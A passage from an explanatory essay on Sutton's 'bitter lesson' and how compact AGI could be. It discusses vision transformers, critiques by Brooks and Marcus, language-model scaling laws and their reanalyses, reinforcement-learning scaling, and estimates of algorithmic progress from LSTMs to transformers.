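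AlexNet is more compatible with the idea of a compact AGI than its reputation suggests. Three people built it with hardware a student could buy, and it transformed image recognition. Researchers have since greatly reduced the compute needed to match its results. But its creators depended on ImageNet, for which nearly 50,000 online workers had sorted and labelled pictures. They also enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies, using their knowledge that these changes don't affect what a picture shows.

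In his 2019 essay, Sutton wrote that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But he also wanted researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space and symmetry, and convolution is one of those ideas.

### The Vision Transformer

A year later, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested a network without most of that knowledge. They cut each image into square patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and fed these as a sequence to a transformer, an architecture designed for language. At that patch size, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. Each layer can combine information from any of the patches, however far apart they are. Before training, the network has no information about which patches are neighbours.

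"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared the Vision Transformer with strong convolutional networks. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. On random subsets of a Google collection, a small version did much worse than a comparable convolutional network with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. With all 303 million, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. The Vision Transformer had also learned the layout of a picture for itself, giving neighbouring patches similar position codes.

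Built-in structure can therefore substitute for data. A convolutional network that has learned to detect an eye in one corner of an image can detect one in any other corner, because it applies the same filter everywhere. A network without this structure needs examples of eyes in many places to do the same. With enough examples, the structure helps little, and it may do harm where its assumption that position doesn't matter is slightly false. In photographs, for instance, the sky is usually at the top.

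Two later results limit the conclusions we can draw from the experiment. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a similar transformer to over 80% accuracy on ImageNet alone, in under three days on one computer. They used many artificially altered images and, for their best results, a convolutional network as a teacher, so the training procedure restored some of the missing knowledge. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on an even larger collection and found that they matched Vision Transformers with similar compute. Convolution had become unnecessary at that scale, but the result does not support Sutton's stronger claim that built-in knowledge holds networks back.

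The amount of data a model needs also depends on the kind of data. Brown University (2026) accepts that the bitter lesson has held in computer vision, but notes that some models for generating three-dimensional objects learned from fewer than a million examples. A three-dimensional object directly contains facts about shape that a network would otherwise have to infer from many photographs. According to the post, this saving still needs to be measured properly.

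### Twenty years of vision papers

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) looks beyond individual successes to what researchers across the field were doing, using papers from 2005 to 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models scored about 200 randomly chosen papers from each year, based on their titles and abstracts. The scores ran from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as how far the paper relied on learning instead of human engineering and how well its method would scale with compute.

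Scores for learning and for scaling rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise similarly, so vision researchers seem to have taken Sutton's advice on learning but not on search. Papers with higher total scores tended to receive more citations, but the score explained at most 17% of the variation in citations within any year, and less than 10% in most years.

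The study used only abstracts from one conference, and no human experts checked its scores. More seriously, its instructions listed "deep learning" and "neural networks" as examples of learning, so a paper could score well by using fashionable terms. The results are decent evidence that the field moved towards general methods, which few people doubt. They can't show whether those methods worked better or how much human design went into them.

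### Brooks and the ingenuity that moved

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (March 2019), arguing that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network and its training procedure, build and label huge datasets, and develop special chips. He gave convolution as an example, and predicted that a network that had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in an image would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

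The Vision Transformer contradicts that prediction. When trained on 300 million images, it needed less computation than competing models. Brooks was right that leaving out the knowledge has a drawback, but the drawback was mainly that the model needed more data.

In 2019 he had a strong argument that datasets build in human knowledge. He cited a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, which no human would do because stop signs are red. He argued that collecting and labelling enough pictures to teach a network this builds in knowledge as much as programming it directly does. ImageNet fits that description. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) instead learned from 400 million pictures and captions already on the internet. It still depended on human knowledge, but nobody had written the captions to teach a machine. CLIP matched a well-known earlier network on ImageNet without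 training on any of the contest's 1.28 million labelled images.

The human design that remains is also more general. Lowe's 128 numbers were useful only for images, and Harpy's boundary rules only for speech. The transformer works for text, images and sound, so it can replace many specialised designs. The same chips can run it for all three, although Brooks had expected each new kind of problem to need new hardware.

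Brooks's reply is most useful as a reminder that more compute alone would not have produced convolution, end-to-end training or the transformer. He was also largely right about cost. He complained that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, and the gap between AlexNet's two graphics cards and the machines that train leading models has widened much further since then.

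### Marcus and open-ended problems

Another critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, accepted much of the history but denied that it generalises. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) observed that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed problems, with a fixed task and a definite answer, while common sense is open-ended. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which a person may need it, such as improvising an air filter repair on Apollo 13.

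Marcus supported this with mistakes by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Given a prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, it gave their location as "at my mom's house". Marcus concluded that AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they had something like explicit knowledge and internal models of the world that they could update and reason about.

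This was a fair reading of Sutton's examples, but the forecast was wrong. Later language models answer such questions routinely, and they came from the approach Marcus doubted, with larger networks, more text and more training. They also handle much more open-ended work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test made up of realistic assignments from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Professionals compared each result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work at least as good in just under half of cases, and by December 2025 a newer model had reached about 71%. The assignments came with clear instructions, so they are still more clearly defined than a real job.

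Marcus can point out that many current systems run code or look up facts, which resembles the hybrid he recommended. But the model controls when these tools are used, and nobody has written a description of the world for it. His distinction is still useful in a weaker form, because progress is still harder to make and measure on tasks that no program can score.

The line between closed and open problems is less firm than Marcus supposed. Predicting the next word of a text is a closed problem, because the text contains the answer. But the texts cover subjects as varied as frogs, laundry and spacecraft, and a network can't predict them well without learning something about those subjects.

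## Language models and their scaling laws

A large language model begins as a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since 2020 researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, for how the network's errors shrink as it gets more parameters, text and compute. Sutton described a broad tendency over seventy years, whereas a scaling law estimates how much ten times the compute will reduce those errors. People often cite these estimates as evidence that AGI must need enormous hardware.

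### Predicting the next token

The training program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The program gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average of these values over a text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Suppose the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 at three positions:

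```
loss       = (0.69 + 2.30 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.30
perplexity = e^2.30 = 10
```

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Blind guessing from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the next token.

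A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a program can store likely tokens in fewer bits. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to about 3.3 bits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. His view is close to the idea behind AIXI, which gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce its observations.

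### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages. They found three formulas for the loss *L*. Each applies when only the quantity in it limits the model:

```
L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076      N = parameters
L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095      D = tokens of training text
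L = (3.1 × 10^8  / C)^0.050      C = compute, in petaFLOP-days
```

A petaFLOP-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Under these formulas, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Within this family of designs, then, choosing good proportions reduced the loss much less than making the model bigger.

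Kaplan and colleagues also advised that, with ten times the compute, developers should make a model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and text should instead grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

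Much of the disagreement came from details of method. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, the 2020 team left some parameters out of its count, which distorts the results for small models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 law and traced the difference to the uncounted compute of the last layer, an overlong warm-up at the start of training, and settings that were not tuned separately for each model size. A smooth scaling curve can therefore still mislead researchers about how to build the next model.

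Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a single formula:

```
L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
```

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the model's size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of training to the exposure time, since an astronomer can increase either one to see finer detail.

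Their published constants for this formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the published curve did not fit them. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a separate reanalysis, found that the margin for one exponent should be more than forty times wider. Both reanalyses still support the main advice, to increase parameters and text in equal proportion.

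### A worked example

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameter. Chinchilla's budget was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected formula predicts its loss as follows:

```
L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / (70 × 10^9)^0.3478 + 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658
  = 1.817  + 0.081                       + 0.075
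  = 1.974
```

With ten times the compute, parameters and text each grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| *A* and *α* | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| *B* and *β* | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with 10 times the compute (221 billion, 4.4 trillion) | 1.854 | 1.921 |
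| Loss with 100 times the compute (700 billion, 14 trillion) | 1.806 | 1.886 |

On the corrected figures, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or less than 3%, and the next lowers it by 0.035. These small reductions add up over a text. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, a fall of 0.053 per token makes the actual wording about 10^23 times more probable.

These smooth, diminishing returns count against two kinds of compactness within this family of designs, because a better transformer of the same design needs both more compute and more learned content. But the law is only a fitted curve. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why loss follows a power law, so nobody can derive from theory how far the curve will continue. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats such laws mainly as a guide to dividing compute between parameters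 and data, a more modest use than forecasting AGI.

### What the formulas leave out

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens reveal little about what a model can do. Suppose a 1,000-token text ends with the answer to a difficult sum. A model that raises its probability for the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9 has learned something useful, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, and another model could achieve the same reduction by predicting commas slightly better.

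Researchers can therefore forecast a model's loss quite well without knowing which abilities the model will have at that loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

The constant *E* estimates how unpredictable a particular collection of text would remain for an ideal member of the same family of models, though it is easy to misread as a limit on AI. The estimate rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data. The formula also doesn't give the least compute that some other program would need to reach a given loss.

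Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before the transformer, on the same text as their transformers. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can directly use every earlier token in the passage. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later ones. Each design had a smooth curve of loss against parameters, and the transformer's was lower.

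Someone who had fitted only the LSTM curve in 2016 would have had a respectable scaling law but overestimated the model size needed to reach any given loss. The transformer's curve could mislead people today in the same way, because it can't rule out a better design, though it doesn't show that one exists.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared ordinary transformers with recurrent ones, which pass the text through the same parameters several times. With the same number of parameters, the recurrent versions did slightly better but used more computation per parameter. Designers can therefore use more compute in place of some learned content, much as a primality test can replace a stored table of primes.

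### The length of the code

The code for a language model is short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses about 300 lines of Python to define a transformer and another 300 to train it. A programmer can use it to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on one machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT's code for the model and its training | 30 kilobytes |
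| The trained model, with 124 million parameters | 0.5 gigabytes |
| The training text, about 9 billion tokens | 38 gigabytes |

The model is more than 10,000 times larger than the code, and the text is more than a million times larger. The gaps are wider for Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and whose training text would fill about six terabytes.

nanoGPT relies on PyTorch, a library with a vast amount of code, so 600 lines may seem like cheating. But in 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, which defines, trains and runs a tiny transformer in 200 lines of plain Python without any such library. It is far too slow for serious use. The library's job is largely to make the same arithmetic fast on many kinds of hardware.

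The leading laboratories' training code is much longer, because it has to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that much research on model design removes obstacles to scaling, such as training runs that become unstable or run out of memory. So some of the length comes from using so much compute. But nobody writes millions of facts about dogs and hospitals into the code, as Cyc's staff did.

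Language models are good evidence both that a short program can produce a broadly capable system and that such a system may need a great deal of learned content.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover only pretraining, but developers now train their models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, usually writing out its reasoning, and a program or another model scores the result. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can learn from its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did.

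OpenAI introduced o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024. Its accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose fairly steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning. It also rose when the model had more time to think before answering. With one attempt per problem, the older GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

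Choosing among many answers is search in Sutton's sense. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed about 88% of the time, and a perfect checker can identify it. Like a chess program, a language model can therefore use extra compute when it runs as well as when it trains.

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, with a different shape. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) and fitted this formula to the share of problems a model solves:

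```
R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)
```

*R0* is the score at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *Cmid* is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* controls the steepness. If the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, *Cmid* is 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1, the model reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method only made learning faster, while others raised the ceiling. Once a model is near its method's ceiling, more compute adds little, so a large gain requires a better method.

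Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model whose pretraining loss has barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, lists o3 at 147 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released less than eleven months later, at 158.6. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was therefore about twice as large as all the progress over those eleven months.

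Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability when reasoning models arrived. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

It is also unclear how long the faster progress will last. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 7, but predicts slower gains once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A laboratory that uses 1% of its training budget for reinforcement learning can do fifty times as much of it by increasing the whole budget by half, but once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, the same increase can only double it.

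The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, one idea roughly doubled the pace at two companies in turn. Yudkowsky could cite the size of that effect, but Hanson could reply that a rival soon achieved it too.

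### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, measured on company code held out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

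METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, by contrast, if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall should be a little smaller than the last.

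This could mean that OpenAI found better designs or that it used more compute, since METR's graph plots loss against dates, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 requires about 37 times the compute. Their exponent comes from web pages and may not apply to OpenAI's code, but a 37-fold increase since GPT-4 is not outlandish. Raschka said he would love to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would make it much easier to distinguish the effect of better designs from that of more compute.

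*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, argues that a backlog explains most of the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it had a working method, it could apply everything it had learned and use the compute that had been waiting. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw criticised METR for leaving this explanation out. The explanation fits the timing well, as well as Mowshowitz's observation that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

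Design still matters under the backlog explanation. If OpenAI had compute that it couldn't use, then better methods made that compute useful. But the explanation does make the sudden change in 2026 weaker evidence of a burst of discovery, because the discoveries may have been accumulating since 2024.

AI may also have contributed. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports that OpenAI says its programming agent Codex played a part in the insights behind the company's recent pretraining. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental improvements could come as early as 2027. That would be a modest form of the self-improvement Yudkowsky expected, although it is taking place inside a company with enormous data centres.

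Better data could also have lowered the loss. Patel and Han trained small models using published designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7. The largest of these models used only 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for big models. Raschka mentions that laboratories also adjust the share of code in the training text. Because OpenAI measures its loss on code, adding code could lower that loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

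Some of the change may come from how the losses were measured. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and that its published losses may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the new method could have hidden some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

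Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers whether companies could use loss to decide when to slow down. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan evidently does not think the scaling laws he helped discover fix how much ability a given amount of pretraining can produce.

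### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton is not sure that language models are the best example of the bitter lesson, though many people regard them that way. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, on Patel's podcast, that they are clearly a way to use massive computation but also a way to put in lots of human knowledge. He argued that a model trained on text learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. It has no goal in the outside world, so it can't find out whether it acted well, and it doesn't keep learning from what happens to it. He expected language models to run out of human text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make them another example of the bitter lesson, in which methods that rely on human knowledge are overtaken.

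His best precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which overtook AlphaGo without human games. But Patel pointed out in an essay a few days after the interview that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so human data hadn't kept it from getting that far. He argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. A network with random parameters would almost never prove a theorem by chance, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. A network that has read a lot of mathematics will sometimes succeed. Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but may have been a necessary step.

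Karpathy accepted that language models are not what Sutton had in mind, but replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has already produced much of that ability. He described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution that is practical with today's technology.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as building knowledge into a program. Sutton's 2019 essay was about researchers who wrote their own understanding of a subject into their programs. Nobody decides how a language model should represent chess or grief, and the same training code works on any text. In that respect the models follow his advice, but they don't discover things as people do, which he also wanted, at least while they learn only from text.

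Reinforcement learning has weakened his objection since then. Huxiu reports that in November 2026, Anthropic's mathematicians and its model Claude published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long. No model could have copied that proof from human text, because nobody had written one. But Claude learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics before it could help find the proof. Nobody has built a comparably broad system without human text, so Sutton's prediction that such a system will win is still untested.

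If he is right, AGI would not obviously be more compact. A machine that learned only from experience could start with less stored knowledge than a language model, but it would have to learn the rest itself. AlphaGo Zero did that for Go in a perfect simulator. No such simulator exists for laundry, medicine or business, so a machine that learned without human text would have to build one, run many copies of itself in the world, or learn from far fewer examples than any current system needs.

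## From LSTMs to transformers: how much progress came from better design

A machine that learned from far fewer examples would need a better design than any current system has. Language researchers improved their designs in the late 2010s by replacing LSTMs with transformers, and several groups have since tried to measure how much compute this change and others saved. If better designs saved a great deal, insight has mattered more than the bitter lesson suggests, and further insights might make AGI possible on modest hardware.

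### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older method needs to match a newer one. Suppose an old design needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.5 and a new one needs 2 × 10^18, a gain of 3. If the old design needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and the new one needs 10^20, the gain at that level is 10. Because the gain changes with scale, the new design is a scale-dependent improvement, and a figure for its gain means little without the loss or amount of compute at which it was measured.

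Gains from separate improvements should multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. If one change gives a 100-fold gain and another a 10-fold gain, the total gain is 1,000-fold, and the first change accounts for two-thirds of it because it supplies two of the three factors of ten.

### How the two designs process text

An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each token it calculates three sets of values between 0 and 1, known as gates. The forget gate sets how much of each number in the memory to keep, the input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory to use at that moment. Each number in the memory changes like this:

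```
new memory = forget × old memory + input × new information
```

If the forget gate stays at 0.9 for fifty tokens, only about 0.5% of the original number is left, but at 0.99 about 61% is left. The network learns during training when to keep information, such as the fact that a sentence has a plural subject. But an LSTM's memory is limited to a fixed size. It also needs the result of each step before it can start the next, so a chip with thousands of processors can't work on all the tokens of a passage at once.

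A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token and combines these lists by a process called attention. For each token it calculates a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With three tokens and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%, so most of the information comes from the first token, however far back it is. A small ordinary network then processes each token's result, and the model repeats both steps in every layer. In training, the whole passage is already known, so the model can process all its tokens at once. But a passage of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons in each round of attention, while an LSTM layer takes only 1,000 steps.

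### Estimates from the historical record

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the first careful measurement, using image-recognition networks, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained well-known networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations on each pass, or 44 times less computation in total. Over the seven years between the two networks, Moore's law made hardware about 11 times more efficient, a smaller gain than the one from better design.

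The figure depends on when AlexNet's training is considered finished, and even more on the target accuracy. AlexNet was already nearly as accurate after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess halved about every eight months, while the same method gave a halving time of about three weeks for 88% accuracy.

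In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for 231 language models. They took the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to transformers and added a term for time, so that later models could reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less text. In their best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

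Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called that number a naive extrapolation, though people often quote it as a measurement, and pointed out that nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They estimated that training compute had grown about a millionfold, so even if the 22,000-fold figure is right, more compute explained over half of the progress. They put the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Their formula made that gain nearly the same at every scale, and they warned that real improvements might vary more with scale.

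*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identified a more basic problem, which is that laboratories decide how much text to use after they have seen how well their methods work. For example, a laboratory with better methods may need less text to beat its rivals. The fit would then underestimate the value of text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time. The exponent for text is about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues, but about 0.37 in controlled experiments. Whitfill's first rough estimate, based on this difference, is that the fit overstates the yearly rate of progress about ninefold.

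Errors in a yearly rate compound, so a correction of that size to the whole trend would reduce 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill doesn't claim that 3 is correct. The two exponents could differ for other reasons, and if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the bias is in the opposite direction and progress has been faster than it looks. But the uncertainty is too large to determine from the historical record how much design improvements contributed. To find out, researchers need to train old and new designs side by side.

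### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this on a small scale. They first replaced the components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
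| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary codes for a token's position | The position codes of the 2017 transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, an earlier function | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

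The total gain is smaller than even these modest figures imply. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four of the components together, the modern version's gain was only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in a Model T because none of the other parts suit it, so the test would make the modern engine look more important than it is.

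The full modern transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then included generous estimates from other work for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, none of which they had tested. This raised the total gain to a factor of about 76, far below 22,000.

### A gap that widens with compute

The missing gains could come from improvements that are worth more at larger scales. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight data-centre GPUs of a type introduced in 2017. The best loss at each level of compute *C*, in FLOP, followed these curves:

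```
LSTM:                loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067
modern transformer:  loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093
```

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponents differ only slightly, but halving the loss above 1.9 takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore rises from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. At the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2017, it would be about 77.

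On these curves, the transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute. The curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, which a modern graphics card can do in a fraction of a second, and the LSTM does better below that. The crossing point is very approximate, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves only from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but Ho and colleagues also noted that older designs can be more efficient at small scales.

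The 1.33-fold gain from modern components, by contrast, hardly changed with scale. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

The second scale-dependent improvement came in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the 2020 advice on balancing parameters and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the corrected balance gives a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute, within the range of 2 to 4 estimated earlier by Ho and colleagues. The calculation uses the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and the corrected constants give a gain of about 2.4. It also assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

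Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the results are:

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 figure, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many small untested improvements could explain the difference.

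This also explains how algorithms can appear to improve steadily when nobody is inventing anything. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who defends the expectation of a compact AGI, asks readers to imagine that researchers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, a comparison with LSTMs would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, although the algorithms had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar case, in which developers add mixture of experts to transformers and keep increasing compute. Efficiency then appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

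### How far the curves reach

A transformer with 29 million parameters, trained on 40 tokens per parameter as in these experiments, uses about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figures are for 65,000 times as much compute, and about 130,000 times as much as the largest LSTM used. The 2023 comparison therefore extrapolates over roughly five orders of magnitude, and even the figure of 77 for 2017 is somewhat beyond the tested range.

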